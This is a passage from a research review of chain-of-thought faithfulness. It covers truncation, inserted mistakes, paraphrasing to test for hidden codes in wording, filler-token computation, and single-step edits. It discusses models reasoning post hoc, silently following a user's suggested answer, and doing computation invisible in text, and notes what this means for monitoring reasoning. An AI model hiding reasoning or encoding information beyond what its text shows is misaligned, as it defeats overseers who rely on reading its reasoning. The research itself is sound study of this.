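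The results with dots suggest that extra length was not enough either, although the rows of dots were shorter than real reasoning. Later experiments use longer filler text. Comparing the dots with the equations is more informative because the two had the same number of characters. On the easier word problems, accuracy was 50.1% with equations and 41.3% with dots. This difference must come from content, though some of it could be due to the equations in the examples. On GSM8K, the equations did not help. Wei and colleagues think those problems are too hard to turn into an equation in one step.

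Lampinen and colleagues (2022), whom Tan cites, did find better performance when explanations came after the answer. The two findings are compatible, because the value of the examples can differ between models and tasks. They also suggest that examples with the reasoning after the answer are a better baseline than the bare question. On the sports task, putting the reasoning first gains 26.3 points over examples with answers only, but 22.8 points over examples with the reasoning second. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of writing the reasoning first, provided that the examples help the model equally in either order.

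### Altering the worked examples

If models learn how to reason from worked examples, examples with bad reasoning should make their answers worse. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by rewriting every example in the prompt. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same 39. Other versions put the steps in the wrong order, or replaced the numbers and the wording with unrelated ones.

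The table gives results for a version of GPT-3 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that take several steps to answer. The Bamboogle scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Worked examples | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Bamboogle score |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
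| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant reasoning | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Invalid examples keep much of the gain from valid ones, 73% on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle. Wang and colleagues give a higher figure, 80–90%, because they count total performance, which includes what the model can do without any reasoning. The net loss on GSM8K is small, but the two kinds of example led to different outcomes on 196 problems, and on 62 of these the model was right only with the invalid examples.

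In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) altered one component of the prompt's examples at a time: symbols (such as numbers), patterns (such as equations) or the surrounding text. PaLM 62B solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems without reasoning and 27.4% with ordinary examples. It solved 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the examples, and 24.4% when the equations were false, as in 5 + 3 = 7. Removing the equations lowered the rate to 21.5%, and keeping only the equations lowered it to 10.0%, about the same as without reasoning. The model's accuracy therefore depended far more on the text than on correct sums.

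False examples did much more damage on the sports task. A normal example says that an athlete plays basketball and that an action belongs to basketball, so a sentence linking the two is plausible. When the examples named the wrong sport, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, below the 71.1% reached without reasoning. On a sorting task, wrong patterns slightly improved the result, from 60.6% to 64.8%. *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023), the published version of the study, concludes that correct examples matter to the extent that they show the model what the task is. The sports result fits this conclusion well, because the task is to match the two sports.

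These experiments changed the reasoning in the prompt, and the model then wrote its own reasoning before answering. Wang and colleagues found that after invalid examples, the reasoning that led to correct answers nearly always contained valid steps. The model still worked step by step, but it did not copy the examples' invalid logic. The experiments therefore don't show that the validity of reasoning is unimportant, because they never tested what happens when the model has to answer from invalid reasoning about the question at hand.

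The irrelevant examples come closer to such a test. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the resulting texts and found 15 irrelevant to the question. Accuracy was lower than with no reasoning, as expected if answers depend on the text. However, the irrelevant examples also ended in answers that did not fit their questions (21 chocolates instead of 39), which could have misled the model directly.

### When reasoning lowers accuracy

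Some of the losses appeared in the earliest tests of the method. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Kojima and colleagues saw a fall from 68.8% to 64.6% on the same set. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Without the request for reasoning, the model chose "child's room", the correct option. With it, the model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and chose "house". The written reasoning seems to have led the model away from the right answer, though one case can't rule out that the model would have switched anyway. Kojima and colleagues also noticed that in arithmetic the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued reasoning and changed it.

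A drop in accuracy shows that the request affected the answers as clearly as a gain does, and it is equally hard to attribute to any one thing the request changed. The smallest GPT model that Wei and colleagues tested scored 20.6% on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA without reasoning and 0.9% with it. Guessing would score about 50%, so bad reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the 0.9%, and most of the model's responses with reasoning probably contained no usable answer.

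Reasoning can lower accuracy in newer models too. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that reasoning raised success by 5 to 9% for two Gemma 4 models and one of OpenAI's open models, but could lower it for Qwen models. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), an instruction to reason reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy from 30.02% to 27.38%. On a second test set, the model's accuracy was 12.80% without reasoning and 36.29% with it. The effect changed direction between two versions of one task, which is a reason not to call reasoning good or bad for a given model.

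*SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, found that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. Gemma's scores were already close to the maximum, so the result does not justify the paper's suggestion that Gemma's reasoning adds nothing relevant to the decision. A model may well rely on its written reasoning for an answer it could also have reached without it.

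### Choosing a fair condition without reasoning

The comparison needs a condition in which the model does not reason, which has become harder to create. Tan found that GPT-3.5 scored 45.8% on GSM8K without a request for reasoning and 77.4% with one, but noticed that the model often wrote out its reasoning unasked. The difference of 31.6 points therefore probably understates what reasoning contributed. To guard against this problem, Sprague and colleagues told the models to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early in the response.

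The same problem affects claims that chain-of-thought prompting is losing its value. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.1% with conventional worked examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the bare question helped such models only marginally. They already reason by default, so this finding shows that the request has become redundant but doesn't show how much they gain from the reasoning itself. *QuantumBench* (2025) partly avoids this problem by testing ten models without a reasoning mode. The request improved many of their scores on quantum science questions, but usually not by much.

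Reasoning that models produce without being asked may not explain every small gain from requesting it. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) pooled results across its models and found that the largest improvement was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy hardly changed even where models gave short responses without the request and long reasoning with it.

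Providers differ in how they let users limit or turn off a reasoning model's reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) lists a cap on reasoning tokens at Anthropic, levels of effort at OpenAI and Google, and an on-off setting at Together AI. It describes its "instant" condition as minimal thinking because the settings do not guarantee that a model does no thinking. In the mechanics study, OpenAI's open models used a low level of reasoning in the "non-reasoning" condition and a medium level in the other.

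Models may also reason in the visible response when their separate thinking is turned off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep thinking when told not to. It checks how often a model writes nothing before its answer, how closely any text it does write relates to the question, and how often that text draws explicit inferences. A researcher who skips such checks may unknowingly compare long reasoning with short reasoning instead of with none.

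Format is again a problem when the model is forced to give a short answer. DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 98 of 100 GSM8K problems when Mehta asked for steps, but it gave a different answer to 44 of the 100 when asked for the number alone. Two different answers cannot both be right, so it solved at most 58 problems without the request for steps, at least 40 fewer. Some of that gap may be due to the format rather than a lack of reasoning, because Mehta limited the short responses to 50 tokens. If the model began to write out steps anyway, the limit may have cut it off before it reached an answer.

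Researchers can also leave the thinking section empty and ask for the answer at once. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compared this method with a prompt for a direct answer in six models. Average accuracy was similar, but the paper cautions that the two methods may succeed on different questions. Both methods may be unfamiliar to a model whose training nearly always included reasoning before the answer. Some of its errors would then come from that unfamiliarity, and the comparison would overstate how much reasoning contributes to accuracy.

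## Cutting short, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Asking a model for reasoning changes the prompt, the format and the text all at once. Researchers can change only the text by letting the model write its reasoning as usual, then altering it before they ask for the answer. Lanham and colleagues tried cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, rewording it and replacing it with dots. Most later designs derive from these four alterations.

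Their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained with human feedback. It answered questions from eight multiple-choice tasks and wrote 100 reasoning texts for each question. The texts averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six. Reasoning models now write far longer texts, so the figures may not apply to them.

Each alteration tests for one way the text could fail to explain the answer. Cutting and corrupting the reasoning test for post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after its answer is settled. Rewording it tests for information hidden in the choice of words, and replacing it with dots tests whether extra computation is enough by itself. Lanham and colleagues had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers, so they don't treat any of these tests as conclusive.

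### Early answering and the area over the curve

For early answering, the researchers showed the model none of each reasoning text, then one more sentence each time, and asked for the answer at every step without letting it reason further. They then counted how often the early answer matched the answer after the full text. If the answers nearly always match from the start, the later sentences are not changing the answer.

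Plotting the share of matches against the share of the text gives a curve that rises to 100%. The area between the curve and the 100% line is the "area over the curve". It is 0 if the answer never changes, and larger if the answer changes often or late.

Suppose that, for three-sentence texts, the early answer matches the final answer in 40% of cases with no text, 50% after one sentence, 70% after two and 100% after all three. The gaps to 100% are 60, 50, 30 and 0 points, so the average gap is 55 points over the first third of the text, 40 over the second and 15 over the last. The mean of these three averages is 36.7 points, so the area is about 0.37. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) approximate the area this way, as a sum of trapezoids, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*.

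Lanham and colleagues calculate the area separately for each length of text, then average the areas, weighting each by how common that length is. If 60% of the texts had three sentences and an area of 0.37, and 40% had four sentences and an area of 0.20, the task's score would be 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 0.20, or about 0.30.

The table gives their scores for early answering and for added mistakes, together with the model's accuracy.

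| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 | +1.02 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 | +4.38 |
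| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 | +2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 | +2.28 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 | +0.77 |

The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA, but in fewer than 10% on the two ARC tasks and OpenBookQA. The AQuA score of 0.44 is higher than it looks, because a blind guess among five options matches the final answer a fifth of the time, so even a model that guessed until the last sentence of a four-sentence chain of thought would score only 0.70.

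However, early answers on AQuA rarely matched the final answer until the last two sentences of the reasoning. The model almost always stated its answer near the end, so some of the late rise in matches could come from copying that answer.

LogiQA has the second-highest score, although reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.02 points. The reasoning changed many answers, so nearly as many must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful even when it does not help, but the result shows only that the reasoning influenced the answers.

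### Adding mistakes

For the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to add a mistake. In one example from its instructions, two people circle a track at 32 and 12 laps an hour, so one completes 20 more laps than the other. The mistaken version changes the speeds to 30 and 10 and the difference to 15. The researchers deleted everything after the mistake, let the assistant continue the reasoning from there, and asked for the answer.

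The tasks ranked in almost the same order as under early answering, which suggests that both tests measure the same thing. Every task scored higher with mistakes than with cuts, for at least two possible reasons. One is that a mistake pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while a cut only removes helpful text. The other is that the model wrote new sentences after each mistake, which can change the answer by chance even when the text contains no error, and the scores do not correct for this. About one rewritten sentence in five may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would make the effect look smaller.

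An unchanged answer has several possible explanations in either test. If the altered text in the raspberry problem says that 6 × 20 = 206 and the model still gives the correct total of 187, it may have ignored the text and calculated the total from the question. It may also have read the text closely and corrected the error by writing 120 in a later line. When the reasoning is cut short, the answer may stay the same because the missing sentences were redundant. A model that has read "6 × 20 = 120" can add 67 without writing the sum down, so it can answer correctly even if it used that sentence.

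A low score on both tests is therefore good evidence that the model did not need the altered part of the text, but weak evidence that it ignored the text. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning, so the text could add little. Reading the sentences after the mistake can show whether the model repaired the error or ignored it, and later experiments that edit a single step do this.

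A changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one because, unless it changed by chance, something about the altered text caused the change. But a model that follows corrupted reasoning may not have needed the correct reasoning to reach its original answer, as Cox and colleagues found when they compared deleting the reasoning with corrupting it.

### Rewording the text

A reasoning text could help the assistant through a code readers do not notice, for example in its punctuation or choice of synonyms. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of a text, then the first two, and so on. The rewording model did not see the question, so nothing prompted it to steer the text towards the right answer. The assistant then continued from the reworded part and answered. The researchers did not base their conclusion on fully reworded texts, because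 these would usually still state the answer.

Accuracy after rewording was close to the original for almost all tasks and lengths. The answers mostly matched the original ones more often as the reworded part grew longer, with slight exceptions for six-sentence texts on AQuA and LogiQA, where the match rate stayed flatter at first. If the wording had carried a code, rewording half of a text should have destroyed half of the message and made the model start again.

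This is good evidence that the exact wording does not carry a code, at least on AQuA, where the text clearly affected the answers. It is weak evidence on ARC Easy, because a model that does not need its text would give the same answer even if rewording destroyed a code in it. The test also cannot detect information that survives rewording, such as the order in which the text considers the options.

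### Do larger models rely less on their reasoning?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often the answer with full reasoning differs from the answer with none, which is the first point of the early-answering curve. The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every smaller model on six. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspect these models could not yet use it.

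They repeated the comparison with sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to control the difficulty. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and all models did so more often on easier sums. The researchers concluded that models seem to reason faithfully on a task only at a certain level of capability on it, and not above that level.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of openly available models. They found similar patterns in two, but with turning points at different model sizes. In the Pythia family, models with about 1 billion parameters changed their answers most. In the Llama 2 family, reliance on reasoning already seemed to be falling at 7 billion, the smallest size available.

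They also found that some small models gave the same answer twice because they were biased toward a particular option. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, kept its answer on 99.6% of ARC Challenge questions, although its accuracy was no better than chance. On TruthfulQA it scored 100% without reasoning, because the right option in that dataset is always A and the model always chose A. When they shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26%.

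To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffle the options, ask again without reasoning, and count how often the model picks the same letter. Their corrected score is

(share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling).

A model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that always answers four-option questions correctly, with or without reasoning, scores 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, because the right option keeps its letter in only about a quarter of the shuffles. Both models look equally "unfaithful" before the correction, but only the second does afterwards.

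An alternative is to show the answer options in one order with reasoning and in a different order without it. On ARC Challenge, this lowered the smallest Pythia model's rate of matching answers from 99.6% to 23.0%, about chance level. The rate for the largest Llama 2 model barely fell, from 76.4% to 75.2%. Bentham and colleagues prefer their formula because the alternative changes the order and the reasoning at the same time.

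After the correction, the score closely tracks accuracy. A linear fit on accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the score across models and tasks before the correction (R² = 0.025) and 74% after it, or 86% with the alternative method. Bentham and colleagues see no reason why a more accurate model should automatically give less faithful reasoning, so they doubt that the measure reveals much about faithfulness.

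Simple arithmetic supports their doubt. A model that is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning cannot change more than 8% of its answers, even if none of its errors coincide. High accuracy without reasoning therefore keeps the rate of changed answers low, whatever the reasoning text does. The finding about size is best read as evidence that larger models can answer more of these questions without writing anything. It doesn't show how they use the text once they have written it.

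Mehta still used the measure in 2026, and scored a reasoning text as faithful whenever the model's direct answer was different.

### Splitting the question into parts

When a model's reasoning text has little influence on its answer, a different format might have more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three formats on 1,200 questions from four tasks, using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote smaller questions and answered each in turn, all in one text. In the third, factored decomposition, the model answered each smaller question in a separate conversation, without seeing the original question. The model then received all the smaller questions and answers together and gave a final answer.

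One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model wrote subquestions about when each band formed, answered them with 1996 and 2004, and concluded that The Shins came first.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Area over the curve for cuts (in points out of 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
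| Answers changed by an added mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The first two formats scored nearly the same when the reasoning was cut short, so the model needed both kinds of text about equally. Yet mistakes changed three times as many answers in the question-and-answer format. A likely reason is that the model treats a short answer such as "1996" as settled, while ordinary reasoning gives it more chances to correct itself. If so, part of the increase comes from the model correcting fewer mistakes.

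The last row adds to this doubt. The prompt included a remark that the user thought a certain wrong option was correct, and the researchers never saw that remark mentioned in the reasoning. Putting the smaller questions in one text made the model more likely to follow the suggestion, although it also made the text more influential. Radhakrishnan and colleagues average these results and rate this format as more faithful than ordinary reasoning, but they do not claim to know how much weight each measure deserves.

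Factored decomposition is the stronger case, because it came out ahead on all three tests. The separate conversations also give a clear reason why it lost less accuracy when the user suggested an answer, since the model could not see the suggestion while answering the smaller questions. Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary reasoning, and only 2.1 points more accurate than answering from examples without reasoning.

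### Filler tokens

The fourth alteration removes the content but keeps the length. Wei and colleagues had put short rows of dots into their worked examples. Lanham and colleagues replaced the model's own reasoning with rows of dots of varying length, up to that of the longest of the 100 reasoning texts for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly with longer rows. A Redwood Research post, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. For models of that time, the benefit of reasoning evidently did not come from extra computation alone.

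A model computes something at every dot, so it could in principle use dots to work on the question. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, to do this. The model had to decide whether any three entries in a list of digit pairs add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots between the list and the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without dots it failed, even after five times as many training steps. On a second task, about pairs of entries, it reached 94% with dots.

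Pfau and colleagues describe how a model can use dots to solve the first task. At each dot, the model adds up one pair of entries. In the next layer, it looks for a third entry that brings the sum to zero, and at the end it checks whether it found one at any dot. It processes all the dots at the same time. Written reasoning can do more, because the model takes each written result back in as input and can start the next step from it. Dots therefore help with many small calculations done in parallel, but not with a long sequence in which each step needs the previous result.

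The model learned this only because its training also included written solutions that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order. It did not learn to use the dots from solutions that took a different route for each problem, as human reasoning does. Pfau and colleagues thought it unlikely that the large models of 2024 would benefit from such filler.

Some newer models do benefit, without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with the problem followed by nothing, by a count from 1 upwards, or by several repeats of the problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations.

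| Model | Problem only | With a count to 100 | With the problem stated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

Filler did not help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on the same problems that Claude Opus 4.5 solved more often with it. The change since 2023 is therefore at least partly due to the models and not only to the choice of tasks. But capability alone does not explain which models benefit. Counting gave GPT-5.2 no clear gain and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 21 points, although repeating the problem helped both.

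Filler improves accuracy much less than real reasoning does. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of 907 fairly easy competition problems with neither, 51.0% with a count to 300, and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Repeated dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting, so the choice of filler mattered little for this model.

In some models, the effect of filler depends on the kind used. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B. In four-digit multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm without worked examples helped the most after ten examples, and vice versa. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) likewise found that the effect on multiple-choice questions depended on the kind and number of filler tokens in smaller open models.

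Baherwani and colleagues also gave 13 recent models a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points in arithmetic and 10.0 in multiplication. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, since it already solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplication problems without filler. GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task.

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% in arithmetic, but the researchers could not themselves insert filler into its responses, and they warn of selection effects. The margin of error on the 91.7% is also about twice as wide as for most other models, which suggests that the figure is based on far fewer responses.

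A gain from filler does not prove that the model works on the question while it reads the filler, because extra tokens also shift the position of the answer and change what the model attends to. In a test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. The gain remained for multiplication without worked examples, so that gain cannot have come from calculations the model made about the particular problem while it read the filler.

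Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, provide better evidence of such calculations in two other models. With filler, accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model must read the question before it can use the filler.

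They then took questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and paired each with another that added the same number to a different fact. They copied the model's stored internal states from one question to the other, but only at the dots. In 13% of pairs, the model gave the other question's answer. Across all the pairs, that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible answers. So the states at the dots must carry information about the particular question, and the model uses it.

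Deleting a reasoning text can therefore remove useful computation as well as content. With a model such as Opus 4.5, filler of the same length is a fairer baseline than no text. Filler can also lower accuracy, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, so measuring both baselines is safest.

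## Changing one step and letting the model continue

Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to reasoning texts and counted how many answers changed, which left open what the model did with each mistake. Jia and Mu use a similar intervention but also classify the text that follows. They split a reasoning text into steps, alter one step, delete everything after it and force the model to continue from there. In the raspberry problem, the model might receive its own text up to an altered "6 × 20 = 206" and have to write the rest. They distinguish three outcomes:

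- **Silent bypass:** The model continues with correct reasoning as if the altered step were not there. It adds 67 to 120 and answers 187.
- **Self-correction:** The model points out the mistake, for example by writing that 6 × 20 is 120 and not 206, and then answers 187.
- **Error propagation:** The model follows the altered step to a wrong answer, such as 273.

Their main experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and altered one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they used five kinds of edit: confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy, or denying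 a factual claim. They could classify 21,238 of the resulting continuations. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy before editing | Error propagation | Self-correction | Silent bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |

Errors propagate more often when accuracy is lower. Jia and Mu conclude that the reasoning text is "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate on all three datasets, followed more of the errors: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH.

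The small DeepSeek reasoning model followed far fewer of the changes, at 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. Jia and Mu treat its low MMLU figure as a break in the pattern, but the results fit the pattern when the datasets are ordered by this model's own accuracy. It was most accurate on MMLU (52.4%), where it followed the fewest changes, and least accurate on BBH (20.2%), where it followed the most, with GSM8K (38.5%) in between.

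Early edits had more effect than late ones. Gemma followed 33.5% of the errors placed a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those placed at three quarters. A late edit has more correct text before it, sometimes including the answer, and fewer steps after it in which the model can go wrong. The error propagation rate was 19.7% with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more.

### Task difficulty or type of edit?

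GSM8K was the easiest dataset and the only one with numerical edits, so its low rate of error propagation could come from the easy problems or from the type of edit. To separate the two, Jia and Mu added the missing combinations. They rewrote the text edits to assert a wrong number and applied them to GSM8K. They applied numerical edits to three computational tasks from BBH and four MMLU subjects. The table shows the percentage of errors that Gemma followed.

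| Task | Numerical edits | Text edits |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Multistep arithmetic (BBH) | 64.5 | 18.6 |
| Boolean expressions (BBH) | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Object counting (BBH) | 16.2 | 24.2 |

They then combined all 28,584 continuations and fitted a logistic regression to predict error propagation from edit type, task difficulty and their interaction. Adding difficulty lowered the deviance, a measure of how poorly the regression fits the data, by 3,567. Adding edit type lowered it by 29.4 and the interaction by 13.8, so difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the total reduction.

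That is a share of the variation the regression explains, not of all the variation in the data. The total deviance is about 32,000 by a rough calculation from the published rates, so the three predictors together explain about 11% of it.

The 98.8% is also hard to reconcile with the table. On multistep arithmetic alone, numerical edits caused 45.9 points more error propagation than text edits. Error propagation was 60.6 points higher on multistep arithmetic than on GSM8K with numerical edits, but only 12.1 points higher with text edits. If the four figures for these two tasks had equal weight, difficulty would account for about 56% of the variation among them, type of edit for 20%, and the interaction between difficulty and type of edit for the rest.

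The regression gives such a different result largely because more than 85% of the continuations had text edits, so the difference between numerical and text edits could explain little of the total variation. Numerical edits also raised error propagation on one BBH task and lowered it on the other two, so their average effect was small.

The difficulty scale is also a problem, because it gives multistep arithmetic its own top level, which contains only numerical edits. The text edits to the same task must therefore be one level lower, with the rest of BBH. The regression then attributes the 64.5% to difficulty, although text edits to the same task gave 18.6%. The choice of levels matters less than the imbalance, because difficulty's share is still 97.1% when all BBH tasks share one level.

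Jia and Mu suggest that a numerical edit corrupts the calculation in an arithmetic task but is off-topic in a logic or counting task. This is plausible, and it means that an edit's effect depends on how well it fits the task. The regression treats all five kinds of text edit as one, so it cannot show such differences among them. On MMLU, Gemma followed 8.5% of the edits that denied a factual claim and 31.0% of those that asserted a wrong answer. This 22.5-point difference is larger than the 18.6-point gap between the MMLU and BBH averages.

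Other results in the study are better evidence that difficulty is the explanation. Each of the five kinds of text edit caused more error propagation on BBH than on MMLU, by roughly 12 to 24 points. Within MMLU, where every question has four options and the edits are the same, the propagation rate rose from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model's accuracy was 93%, to 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

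Jia and Mu regard the comparison within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, and it gives good reason to think Gemma follows errors more often in subjects where it is less accurate. The size of the gap between datasets is less certain because of the scoring errors on BBH. In the hand-checked random sample, error propagation was 24% on BBH and 15% on MMLU.

### Selected answers and a visible question

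The filter for correct answers kept 760 of 879 questions (86%) on GSM8K but only 3,191 of 5,511 (58%) on BBH. When a model is right only 58% of the time, some of its correct answers are lucky guesses or answers it only slightly favored, and almost any change to the text could alter them. Harder tasks would then show more error propagation even if the model relied on its text to the same degree on every task.

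Jia and Mu acknowledge that the filter probably favours BBH questions near the limit of the model's ability. They argue that comparisons within a dataset still hold because the filter biases all difficulty levels in the same direction. However, the bias probably grows with difficulty, so it could produce part of the trend. Harmless edits to the same steps would show how many answers change anyway, but all seven kinds of edit in the study were misleading.

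The question also stays in the input while the model continues, so if the model bypasses the altered step without saying so, that shows only that it did not need the step. It may normally take the 120 from its text and recalculate only when something looks wrong.

Jia and Mu also say that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so someone monitoring the model can learn nothing from the text. The data do not establish this, because they fit equally well with the reading that error propagation measures how hard it is for the model to reach the answer without the altered step. Hiding the question during the continuation would show how often the model relied on it to bypass that step.

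### Bypass or self-correction?

The error propagation label depends only on whether the final answer is wrong. The two people who checked 500 continuations agreed on the label every time, but their agreement does not show that the altered step caused the wrong answer. Jia and Mu also measured what share of the words or numbers introduced by an edit reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K the share was 37.6% for error propagation and 27.4% for bypass. On BBH it was 1.7% and 0.8%. The share is higher for error propagation on both benchmarks, as we would expect if the altered steps caused the wrong answers, but the differences are small.

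The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less stable. Claude Haiku, a language model, judged the cases that a keyword rule could not classify. When Jia and Mu had all 15,336 continuations with correct answers judged again under four different prompts, the share classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

One altered step claimed that "not(True)" is true. Gemma treated the expression as false in its continuation, without comment, and reached the right answer. This is self-correction under the main judge prompt because the model used the correct value. The human annotators classed it as bypass because nothing in the text shows that the model had noticed the error. Their sample included 119 continuations that the study had labelled self-correction, and they classed 86 of these as bypass. The 36.3% rate of self-correction on MMLU is therefore probably much too high.

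Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, had already classified models' recoveries from errors by hand, because they could not get a language model to do it accurately. They changed a number in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems and let the model continue. They call a recovery faithful if the continuation identifies the mistake, redoes the calculation or gives the right value directly after the error, and unfaithful if the right value appears later without explanation. The table shows the percentage of errors from which the models recovered on GSM8K when the number was 1 or 101 too high.

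| Model | All recoveries (+1) | Faithful recoveries (+1) | All recoveries (+101) | Faithful recoveries (+101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 97.8 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.7 | 2.7 | 89.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.7 | 2.6 | 79.3 | 7.0 |

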